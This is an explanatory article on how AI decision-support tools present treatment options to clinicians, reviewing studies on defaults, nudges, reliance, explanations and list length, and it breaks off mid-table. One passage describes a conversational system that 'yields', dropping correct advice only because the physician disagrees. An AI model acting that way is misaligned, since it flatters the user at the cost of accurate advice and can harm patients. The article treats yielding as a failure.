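# Presenting options in AI decision support: defaults, deference and nudging

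## What advisory systems show and who decides

An advisory system is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to choose drugs and tests, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and control rooms use them to diagnose faults. In medicine they are called clinical decision support, and the person deciding is a clinician (any health professional who decides on a patient's care). How much good an advisory system does depends partly on its accuracy and partly on its presentation, meaning what appears on the screen, when it appears, and what happens if the clinician disagrees.

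### One patient and twelve plans

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer receive enough blood. A physician in intensive care then chooses among intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels) and diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys. All of them carry risks. Vasopressors, for example, can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI information in sepsis care, describes continuing uncertainty about whether to start vasopressors early or try fluids first.

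Suppose the hospital has a system like the one Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. It considers twelve plans, each combining one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one, or several). For each new patient, the software retrieves the hundred most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and ranks the plans by the share of each group who died in hospital, lowest first. The top-ranked plan may not save the most patients, because doctors may have used it mainly on people who were less ill to begin with. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* leaves open whether advice learned from such records can ever lead to better outcomes than clinicians reach without it.

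The designer now has a ranking and must decide what the physician sees. The screen could list only the twelve risk estimates. It could show the top plan alone as a recommendation, the best three plans, or the worst three with a warning; Sivaraman and colleagues tested formats of this kind with critical care physicians. The top plan could also be already selected in the order form. The choices the system displays are called the option set, which is narrower than the set of choices open to the physician. For example, she might prefer to give a little fluid and add a vasopressor only if the blood pressure does not respond, a plan that is not among the model's twelve.

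The designer must decide when the advice appears. It can appear as soon as the clinician opens the chart, or only after she has entered her own plan. Requiring her plan first is a forcing function, an interface step that makes a person think or commit before seeing or accepting advice. The designer must also decide whether the system should give no advice when the patient resembles few past cases, and what it should do after an override, which is a decision to act against the system's advice or default.

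### From alerts to assistants

Decision support began with rules written by experts, which MYCIN used in the 1970s to select antibiotics. Early designers expected software eventually to replace the clinician's judgement. According to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, the more modern aim is for clinician and system to make better decisions together than either would alone. The law defines decision support separately, which helps determine which products count as medical devices. Rules later moved into the electronic medical record as alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact harmfully, and as order sets, which gather the usual orders for a condition on one form. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* reports that most decision support still consists of rule-based alerts, which often lack specificity, arrive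 at a bad moment or miss the clinical context. The same article cites a common design rule, the "five rights", most of which concern presentation: the right information, person, format, channel and time.

Risk scores give a number where a rule gives a yes or no. Older scores work on paper. A clinician adds points for age and other findings, and the total corresponds to an observed risk. *Interval Coded Scoring* mentions one example, the CURB-65 score for pneumonia. Newer scores come from machine learning and run inside the medical record. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in this way in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The newest systems are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can read notes and write advice in ordinary language. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported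 that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records, has released a tool that drafts notes and recommends orders. Clinicians can also ask ChatGPT questions about an Epic record, in some hospitals without leaving the patient's chart, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed twelve clinicians working through difficult cases. Those left to use an LLM as they liked mostly used it to look things up and confirm what they already thought.

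### Defaults and nudges

Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) begin *Choice Architecture* by observing that people always choose in some setting and don't notice many of its features. They call whoever arranges that setting a choice architect. The designer of the sepsis screen is one whether or not she wants to be, because even a bare list of twelve plans must appear in some order.

A nudge is a change in the presentation of choices that steers behaviour without removing options or materially changing the money, time or effort they require. A default is the choice that takes effect if the person does nothing. Yoong, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines*, treat the default as one kind of nudge, alongside others such as cues and comparisons with colleagues. If the sepsis system ticks the top plan in advance,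 it sets a default, which is also a nudge. Sorting the plans by risk is a nudge but sets no default. If the software blocks orders for more than a litre of fluid, it removes an option. If it requires a phone call to a senior colleague first, the requirement probably adds too much effort to count as a nudge.

### Three things called deference

Writers on advisory systems use "deference" for three different events, so a sentence such as "the system should encourage deference" can mean nearly opposite things.

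Deference most often means that the clinician relies on the system. Over-reliance, or automation bias, is accepting wrong advice, while under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) places appropriate reliance between the two and defines it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A clinician who accepts everything an excellent system recommends will make good decisions even if she lacks this ability.

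Computer scientists say a system "defers" when it withholds its own answer and hands the case over to the person. The sepsis system defers if it shows no ranking for a patient unlike any in its records.

A system yields when it changes its stated view because the user disagrees, without new evidence. This happens mainly in systems that hold a conversation. For example, a system may advise a physician to give a patient more fluid, then withdraw that advice when she types that a scan shows a failing heart. That is a response to evidence. The system yields if she types only that she disagrees and it changes its advice anyway, in which case it may have dropped a correct objection when she needed it.

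### The arithmetic of advice

Simple algebra shows when advice helps. Let u be the share of decisions a clinician gets right without the system's advice, and let a be the share the system gets right. Suppose each case has one right and one wrong answer, and the clinician keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it. Advice can then change her decision only when she and the system disagree.

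If she is wrong and the system is right, she gains by accepting its advice, which she does with probability r1. If she is right and the system is wrong, she loses by accepting, which she does with probability r2. When the errors of clinician and system are independent, the change in accuracy is:

**net gain = (1 − u) · a · r1 − u · (1 − a) · r2**

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser. Subtracting the person's own accuracy from that formula gives the expression.

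Suppose a clinician who is right 70% of the time on her own (u = 0.70) sees 1,000 patients with the help of a system that is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80). She switches to the system's answer in 60% of cases where she is wrong and it is right (r1 = 0.6), and in 30% of cases where she is right and it is wrong (r2 = 0.3). Alone, she would get 300 patients wrong. The system is right about 240 of these, and she accepts its correction in 144. Of the 700 she would get right, the system is wrong about 140, and she gives up her correct answer in 42. With the system, she makes 102 more correct decisions, and her accuracy rises from 0.70 to about 0.80.

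Now let u = 0.50, a = 0.40 and r1 = r2 = 0.6. She corrects 120 errors and makes 180 new ones, so accuracy falls to 0.44. When r1 and r2 are equal, the formula simplifies to r · (a − u). If a clinician cannot tell good advice from bad, following a system more accurate than she is improves her accuracy, and following a less accurate one lowers it. Either effect grows the more often she follows the advice.

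In real data, people seem cautious about accepting AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. People whose first answer was wrong took correct AI advice in 34% of cases. People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 80% of cases, so r2 is about 0.20. Correct advice contradicted the person's first answer in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice did in 13%. Based on these rounded averages, the net gain in accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points (0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20), out of a possible 21.

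A richer interface may lead people to follow an AI's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces for an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance, here the share of trials in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with a single overall recommendation to 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The gain came from participants following the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right, and not from getting better at spotting its errors. The same change would have done harm if the AI had been less accurate than its users.

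The formula makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true because a confusing case is confusing for everyone. In the data of Berger and colleagues, when the AI had wrongly contradicted one person, a second person who had not seen its answer rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. Shared errors lead to fewer disagreements, so a discerning clinician has less to gain. The formula also has no term for advice that the clinician adapts. A physician advised to give a litre of fluid and one vasopressor may give the fluid and change the rest, which is neither acceptance nor refusal. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and clinicians who are shown twelve plans have many opportunities to do it.

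The first worked case also raises the question of who should decide, because the assisted clinician scored 0.802 and the system alone would have scored 0.80. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that Adam Rodman, a physician who has run trials of AI assistance, pressed this point at a 2025 symposium on nudges in health care. He wants clinicians to move from "in the loop", where they make each final decision, to "on the loop", where they supervise. He sees the individual provider's liability as the biggest obstacle. But the system's score is an average, which can hide the cases that matter most. The sepsis system looked better than the treating clinicians overall, yet its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Berger and colleagues propose a different division of labour, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person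 settles any disagreement. This beat ordinary advice by about 4.5 points across the ten datasets, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Even with the same interface, r1 and r2 vary with the clinician's confidence and experience, and perhaps with her decision style. Decision style is a stable tendency in how someone makes decisions, such as a preference for effortful analysis or discomfort with uncertainty.

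### What studies measure

Claims that an advisory system "works" rest on different measures. The easiest to collect is agreement with the advice, such as whether a physician ordered the plan that the system ranked first. High agreement may only mean that she would have ordered it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the person's first decision already matched the advice. To detect reliance, researchers must record a decision before the advice arrives and see whether it changes. Even then, a change towards the advice is an improvement only if the advice was good.

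Researchers measure decision quality by comparing the choice with a reference answer, such as a biopsy result for a skin lesion. There is no such test for septic shock, so researchers use a substitute, such as the expert panel ratings that Sivaraman and colleagues used. Patient outcomes matter most, but clinicians make many decisions about an intensive care patient over many days, and it is hard to attribute survival to any one of them.

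A nudge can change clinicians' behaviour without improving patients' health. Yoong and colleagues reviewed 42 randomised trials that used nudges on clinicians, often together with other measures. Of 57 outcomes, 86% moved in the intended direction, about half of them significantly. Those outcomes measured what clinicians did, such as whether they prescribed in line with a guideline. Whether patients did better depends on how good the guideline was and how well it fitted them.

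The broadest recent overview is *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. It includes 45 studies published from June 2013 to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirty-three studies measured performance (usually accuracy), 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, and 20 measured attitudes such as trust. Only five measured all three, so when AI help failed to improve decisions, the reason was often unclear.

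Researchers had studied expertise more than any other factor. In nine studies AI assistance helped experts and non-experts about equally, in six it helped non-experts more, and in two it helped experts more. Experts tended to accept advice less often, which protected them from the system's errors but also meant they missed its corrections. Whether this helps them overall depends on how their own accuracy compares with the system's, which explains some of the variation between studies. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that designers should aim for "appropriate trust", where users accept advice only when it deserves to be accepted, instead of trying to raise trust in general.

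Explanations of the AI's reasoning also had mixed results. Of the thirteen studies that tested their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow incorrect advice. Clinicians' prior attitudes predicted their behaviour more consistently. Those who distrusted AI generally accepted less of its advice, but no study checked whether this made their decisions better or worse.

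It would be unwise to apply these results directly to the septic patient. Thirty-six of the 45 studies concerned diagnosis, and 29 used images or video. Twelve used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had scripted, three used an LLM, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Very few studies varied how the advice was presented. Two compared communication styles, and one compared giving advice before the clinician's own assessment with giving it afterwards.

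## Whether to recommend a treatment or only supply information

A designer can have the software do almost any part of the reasoning that leads from a patient's measurements to a treatment order, and leave the rest to the clinician. Supporters of systems that only supply information expect clinicians who do more of the reasoning to catch more of the system's mistakes, but experiments only partly support that expectation.

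### From data to directive

At one extreme, the physician with the septic patient sees only data, such as blood pressure, urine output and the fluid given so far. She has to notice what matters, work out why the pressure is low, think of plans and predict their effects. She may miss a slow trend, or settle on a cause too early and look only for findings that fit it. A summary that highlights abnormal values makes the trend easier to spot, but it can draw her attention to the wrong value. It can also look complete when nobody has taken an important measurement.

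A risk estimate, such as a 30% chance of dying in hospital, leaves a doctor to decide on the treatment. It may not help with that decision, because a high risk of death does not show whether more fluid would lower it. Separate estimates for each treatment plan are more relevant to the decision, though the way doctors chose patients for each plan in the past can still distort them.

The system could instead list evidence for and against each option. Falling urine output might count in favour of more fluid, and rising oxygen needs against it. The physician then weighs the evidence herself, which takes time, and she may read only the side she already favours.

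When the system gives a directive such as "start one vasopressor and give no more fluid", the clinician only has to check it. This is quick, and it gives an inexperienced clinician somewhere to start. But a thorough check would mean repeating most of the system's reasoning, and a clinician who is too busy for that can only take the directive on trust or ignore it. A directive also settles questions that can't be answered from data, such as how much discomfort a frail patient would accept for a slightly better chance of survival.

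In practice, a recommendation usually comes with a risk estimate or an explanation, so an experiment that finds a benefit may not show which part produced it.

### Information and recommendations in trauma care

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares supplying information with recommending treatment in the care of badly injured children. The treating team has minutes to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

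The researchers first asked physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what a system should display. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted recommended treatments, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive one, and 15 wanted the patient data behind the advice. Only three wanted to see how well the model performed, although whether following its advice is worthwhile depends partly on its accuracy. In interviews with nine emergency physicians, some found risk levels hard to act on. One said they would respond to a "medium risk" label by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Yet the physicians also wanted to be free to ignore advice they thought was wrong.

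In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health systems each worked through 12 simulated cases. The researchers based the cases on real patients for whom the decision about one of the two treatments was close. In each case, a recorded voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish answering. They had no AI help in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation about each treatment when the report ended. The researchers scripted these recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

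The analysis covered 816 decisions. With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.80 times as high as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the summary could have made correct decisions somewhat less likely or considerably more likely. The difference between the two displays was also not significant. The trial therefore supports giving clinicians the fuller display rather than no help, but it doesn't show that recommendations are better than information. It also can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk estimate, because the two appeared together.

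The recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement with the fuller display. In 134 of the 408 decisions with that display, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Correct recommendations led people to replace a wrong answer with a right one only 15 times. Among answers that participants settled before the report ended, 64% were right with the fuller display and 55% with the summary alone, although both displays had shown the same information up to that point. Chance may explain some of the remaining improvement.

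Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and several said a conflicting recommendation was a reason to think again. Twelve ignored them, some because the advice seemed to lack nuance and others because they knew nothing about how the system had learned. Some participants feared legal trouble or distrust from colleagues if they went against a recommendation, and one trainee surgeon thought going against one would be harder for junior staff. Few worried about the summary, which one participant called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that clinicians may examine a summary less critically than a recommendation, even though a summary can also mislead them. They suggest that displays mark what nobody has measured yet.

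### Instruction or description

A designer can also keep the same model and change only how directly its advice is worded. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The man's race and religion were varied at random.

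One group decided without AI. The others received advice from a language model, which for some participants was biased towards suggesting police help when the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups of men significantly differently. With biased instructions, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased descriptions, neither difference was significant. Non-experts showed the same pattern.

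Description also weakened the influence of advice from the unbiased model. An instruction from that model to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. The flag had no significant effect on non-experts. Description seems to lower the chances of accepting both wrong advice (r2) and correct advice (r1). Clinicians did show one sign of better judgement, which was that they responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have thought the biased model advised calling the police too often.

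The experiment also changed slightly more than the wording. When the model favoured medical help, the descriptive version showed no flag. The instructions had also already linked violence to calling the police, so participants could easily turn the description into an action. A physician who reads that a septic patient has a high risk of dying has much more to work out before deciding what to do.

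*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cited evidence that prescriptive advice biases decisions more, and so showed physicians predicted outcomes instead of treatment recommendations.

A later test in sepsis care had the opposite result. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases in which the system's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended plan chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw only plans to avoid. Neither group differed significantly from physicians working unaided, who chose an optimal treatment in 47.1%. Always following the recommended plan would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The warnings also influenced physicians' choices. When the warnings wrongly covered good treatments, physicians chose the listed plans 4.1% of the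 time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because of the number of possible answers. On the crisis line, participants could only accept the advice or do the opposite. In sepsis care, a physician can revise a poor recommendation. Physicians who received a weak plan often adapted it slightly, and the adapted plans were often better.

### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support should not centre on the machine's answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, and only three preferred Bluster. He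 calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

Miller argues that people fixate on recommendations. Once they see one, they look for reasons to accept or reject it and neglect other possibilities. Explaining the recommendation may not help, because it answers a different question from the one the person began with. The physician wants to know why her patient's blood pressure is low, but the explanation tells her why the software ranked a plan first, so she now has two questions to work through. Miller draws on studies of experts, who tend to use intuition to find a few plausible explanations and then look for evidence about each one, and he argues that software should support that process. If the physician proposes a diuretic, an evaluative system might show her the evidence for it, that the patient has accumulated fluid and needs more oxygen, and the evidence against it, that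 his blood pressure is low.

Miller intends this approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. That would rule out many routine alerts, and probably decisions made in 30 seconds, as in the trauma experiment. The show of hands is also weak evidence, because people may not like what helps them. Miller cites experiments in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance somewhat but were the least popular designs. Also, a physician who never thinks of a diuretic will not ask about one. Miller answers that the software may help people find a manageable set of options, but this would make Prudence a little more like Bluster.

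Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working method. They measured how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

**weight of evidence = log [ P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding, if it is false) ]**

A finding's weight is positive if it supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it. Suppose a finding appears in 60% of patients with heart failure and 15% of patients without it. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. Adding the weight to the logarithm of the earlier odds gives the logarithm of the new odds. If the patient had a 20% chance of heart failure (odds of 1 to 4), the finding raises it to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). A second finding that is half as common in patients with heart failure as in those without it has a weight of about −0.69,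 which lowers the chance to 33%.

The simple sum works only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Otherwise, two signs of the same fluid overload would be counted as separate evidence. The person may also know that some evidence is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in an image of a skin lesion, which a model might weigh heavily but a clinician should ignore.

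They tested the method on members of the public who judged from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price bands, also without a prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. Its decisions agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often than the first group's did, but they also agreed with the correct predictions slightly less often.

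This is encouraging, but three price bands and six features fit easily on a screen, unlike twelve treatment plans and several days of intensive care records. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also reports an experiment in which evidence for and against each option did not significantly improve decisions, and participants engaged little with it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) nevertheless applies the approach to medicine, with a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin lesion.

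The trauma study does not settle the matter. Its researchers borrowed from Miller when they sketched their displays, but the summary they tested did not respond to a clinician's hypothesis.

### What different information does to a plan

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* treats a screen as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which may affect thinking in its own way. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding on four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with AI help. They identified eleven ways in which the eight kinds of information on the screens influenced reasoning.

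Physicians adapted the system's recommendations mainly when these were more aggressive than their usual practice. In one case the system suggested a second vasopressor. Many physicians agreed that the patient might need it eventually, but delayed it to see how she responded to fluid first.

Physicians chose between plans when the system showed that similar patients had done better on one of them. One physician compared the risks of doing nothing and of giving a diuretic, and chose the diuretic because its predicted outcome was better. Other clinicians' choices also influenced physicians. In a case where many participants were weighing fluid against a vasopressor, everyone who saw that most clinicians had not given vasopressors chose fluid. These comparisons helped only physicians who already had more than one plausible plan in mind. The consensus among past clinicians also reflects habit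 and may be wrong.

When the predicted risks were similar, or past clinicians had made many different choices, physicians recognised that no option was clearly better. Some found this reassuring and followed their usual practice. That reassurance can be false, because the system compared each patient with only 100 similar cases. If 50 of them received each of two plans and death rates were 20% and 30%, the difference would not be statistically significant, but if it were real, a physician would very much want to know about it.

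Merely mentioning a treatment also had an effect. In one case, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six physicians without AI help considered them. A system that waits for the physician's own hypothesis would not have had this influence, good or bad. Unusual features of the patient prompted some physicians to re-examine the case, while features typical of similar patients had no visible effect.

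The physicians wanted this help most for decisions that guidelines don't cover, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. For standard decisions, they mainly wanted the system to confirm that they were following the guideline. In difficult cases, they preferred statistics about real patients to broad recommendations. There is better evidence that this information influences decisions than that it improves them, because the researchers did not measure improvement.

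### Whether explanations expose bad advice

An explanation could, in principle, make a recommendation safe to use. If a physician sees that the system relied on a faulty blood pressure reading, she can reject the advice. But she must read the explanation, the explanation must reveal the flaw, and she must know enough to recognise it.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied 457 American clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

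Clinicians may not read the explanation. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Each clinician considered 12 cases, some with only the ordinary information and others with an AI system's advice as well. The system explained its advice on separate pages, which clinicians opened only 9% of the time. When they did, they spent about a quarter of their time for that case on those pages.

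Clinicians in this study could nevertheless identify and ignore incorrect advice. They rarely opened the explanations, so they must usually have done this another way, probably by comparing the advice with the patient's data and the national guidance on switching, which they could also see. Advice still influenced some decisions, mostly towards keeping patients on intravenous treatment. The clearest change came in a case where the AI and a separate guideline-based system both advised against switching. Half the participants did not think the AI had changed their decisions, so asking clinicians whether advice affects them may not reveal much.

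Explanations also added little to the effect of advice in an earlier intensive care experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). Doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressors after seeing a dose from their peers, a dose from an AI, or an AI dose with an explanation. All three had a similar effect on how much prescriptions varied between doctors. Variation grew when the suggested dose was higher than doctors normally gave and shrank when it was lower. Advice can also sway a doctor who has already chosen a dose. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a simulation in which both safe and unsafe advice came with explanations.

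Explanations can even make matters worse. Several studies cited by Le and colleagues found that they made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Miller describes research in which people felt they understood a system better after reading explanations that contained no useful information. He also points out that a typical explanation gives the case for the system's answer and against the alternatives. Someone trying to catch a mistake also needs the case against the system's answer.

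The clinicians in the antibiotic study said their trust would depend mainly on clinical evidence that the system worked. This evidence doesn't need to appear beside every recommendation. A hospital can examine it before installing the system and teach staff where the advice tends to fail, which may be more useful than a page they open one time in eleven.

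## How many options to show

A designer who displays treatments must also decide how many to show. If the screen shows only one, the value of the advice depends on the system's first choice. If it shows several, the clinician has to compare them, and she may find this so difficult that she leaves the current treatment unchanged. The main evidence for this effect is an experiment from 1995, whose result later researchers have struggled to repeat.

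### One drug or two

For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed physicians written scenarios, each in one of two versions assigned at random. In one scenario, 287 family physicians in Ontario decided how to treat a patient with osteoarthritis. Every option included a referral to a surgeon. Some physicians could also start one new drug, and others could start either of two.

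Of the physicians who could start a patient on one drug, 72% did so. Of those who could choose between two, only 53% prescribed either. This is strange, because a physician who prefers the first drug to no drug should still prefer it to no drug when a second becomes available. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians prescribed neither drug because they found it hard to decide between them. They found similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck, and among 41 Ontario legislators deciding about hospital closures.

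The article called such influences "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to the Stanford University News Service. It still became well known, and Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations of it. The obvious lesson for designers was to keep lists short.

*Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (Roswarski and Murray, 2006) repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 192 primary and emergency care physicians in Indiana. Overall, 54.5% prescribed a new drug when there was one to consider and 56.0% when there were two. The original effect still seemed to appear among physicians who did not supervise medical students, of whom 33.3% put off the decision with one drug and 63% with two. Roswarski and Murray suggest that supervising students protects physicians from the bias. However, they also looked at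 experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and testing that many characteristics can easily produce one difference by chance (this one had a p-value of 0.04).

### One alternative or several

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger online test with 402 American physicians. Each physician considered two patients. The first was an updated version of the osteoarthritis patient, and the existing plan was again to refer the patient to a surgeon without a new drug. The second had back pain and wanted another three days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began that order, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. The control group saw one alternative drug for each patient. The other group saw two for the first patient and two, three or four for the second.

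Physicians left the existing plan in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw more. After adjustment, the odds of leaving it were 1.90 times as high with more than one alternative (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). The share rose more for the patient with back pain (from 30.5% to 56.4%) than for the patient with osteoarthritis (from 57.5% to 67.8%).

Showing more than two alternatives made no visible difference. For the patient with back pain, 55.2% of physicians chose an alternative when they saw two, 58.8% when they saw three and 55.2% when they saw four. But each of these groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so the trial could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points.

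A longer list would also draw more people away from the existing plan if they picked at random. Someone who guesses leaves the plan half the time with one alternative, two-thirds of the time with two, and 80% of the time with four. Altinger and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the share of physicians leaving the plan stopped rising after two alternatives. They also excluded physicians who answered too fast or failed attention checks. For the back pain patient, the share rose about 25 points between one alternative and two. It would have risen 17 points if every physician had guessed, but the samples are too small to firmly distinguish the two figures. Guessing by some physicians could explain the ten-point rise for the patient with osteoarthritis.

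Altinger and colleagues offer another explanation. Physicians may have sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, then taken the larger number of anti-inflammatories as a hint about what to prescribe. In an experiment they cite, physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the form grouped those treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately.

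The two later studies make the 1995 result look less like a general rule. When physicians could choose between two drugs for osteoarthritis, 53% prescribed one in the 1995 Ontario study, 56% in Indiana and 68% in the 2025 trial. When only one drug was available, the shares were 72%, 55% and 58%. The Ontario physicians differed mainly in their high rate of prescribing when only one drug was available. Treatment habits for osteoarthritis vary between places and have changed since 1995, so the reason may have little to do with the number of drugs offered.

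The 2025 trial shows that a longer list can get physicians to depart from a plan, but it provides less evidence about whether they were right to do so. The researchers sensibly isolated the effect of the number of options by choosing drugs with similar risks and benefits, drawing each physician's list at random from a longer one, and telling physicians to assume that there was no single right answer. Replacing an opioid with an anti-inflammatory is probably an improvement for many patients with back pain, but the trial did not measure the quality of any decision.

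### How good the sepsis advice was

One treatment plan for a patient with sepsis may add fluid while another removes it, and a physician who picks the wrong one can harm the patient. Before testing how to present such options, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the quality of their system's recommendations using the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data.

Because those patients can't be treated again, the researchers estimated what would have happened using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended. Survival added 15 points to a patient's score, death subtracted 15, and changes in organ function moved the score by small amounts. By this measure, following the system scored 2.97 points higher than following the doctors' actual decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The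 system's recommendation matched the doctors' choice about fluid 67.6% of the time and about vasopressors 90.5% of the time.

The advantage disappeared in some complicated cases. When the plausible treatments differed widely, the system scored an estimated 1.43 points below the doctors. For patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems, it scored an estimated 2.98 points below them. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but in both groups the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did with other patients. Severe illness alone did not have this effect. Among patients with high organ failure scores, the system's estimated advantage was 2.37 points, close to the overall figure.

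These estimates have the usual weakness of old records, but they gave the researchers reason to worry. The system's advice was least reliable in complicated cases, which are the ones physicians most want help with.

### One plan, several plans or plans to avoid

The researchers then selected six complicated cases and recruited 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician considered four to six of the cases and, for each, chose a treatment plan for the next four hours from a list of 14 to 16. The list included the system's twelve plans and a few conditional ones, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid did not help.

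The researchers assigned each physician at random to one of three formats. "Recommended Treatment" showed the single plan with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" listed the two or three plans with the lowest risk, closer to the kind of list the US regulator has preferred. "Options to Avoid" listed the one to three plans with the highest risk. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice and saw advice in all the others. The researchers expected the two less direct formats to leave physicians more room for their own judgement and so protect them from bad advice.

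Five experienced intensive care physicians had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. Each case had between one and four optimal plans.

| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
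| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
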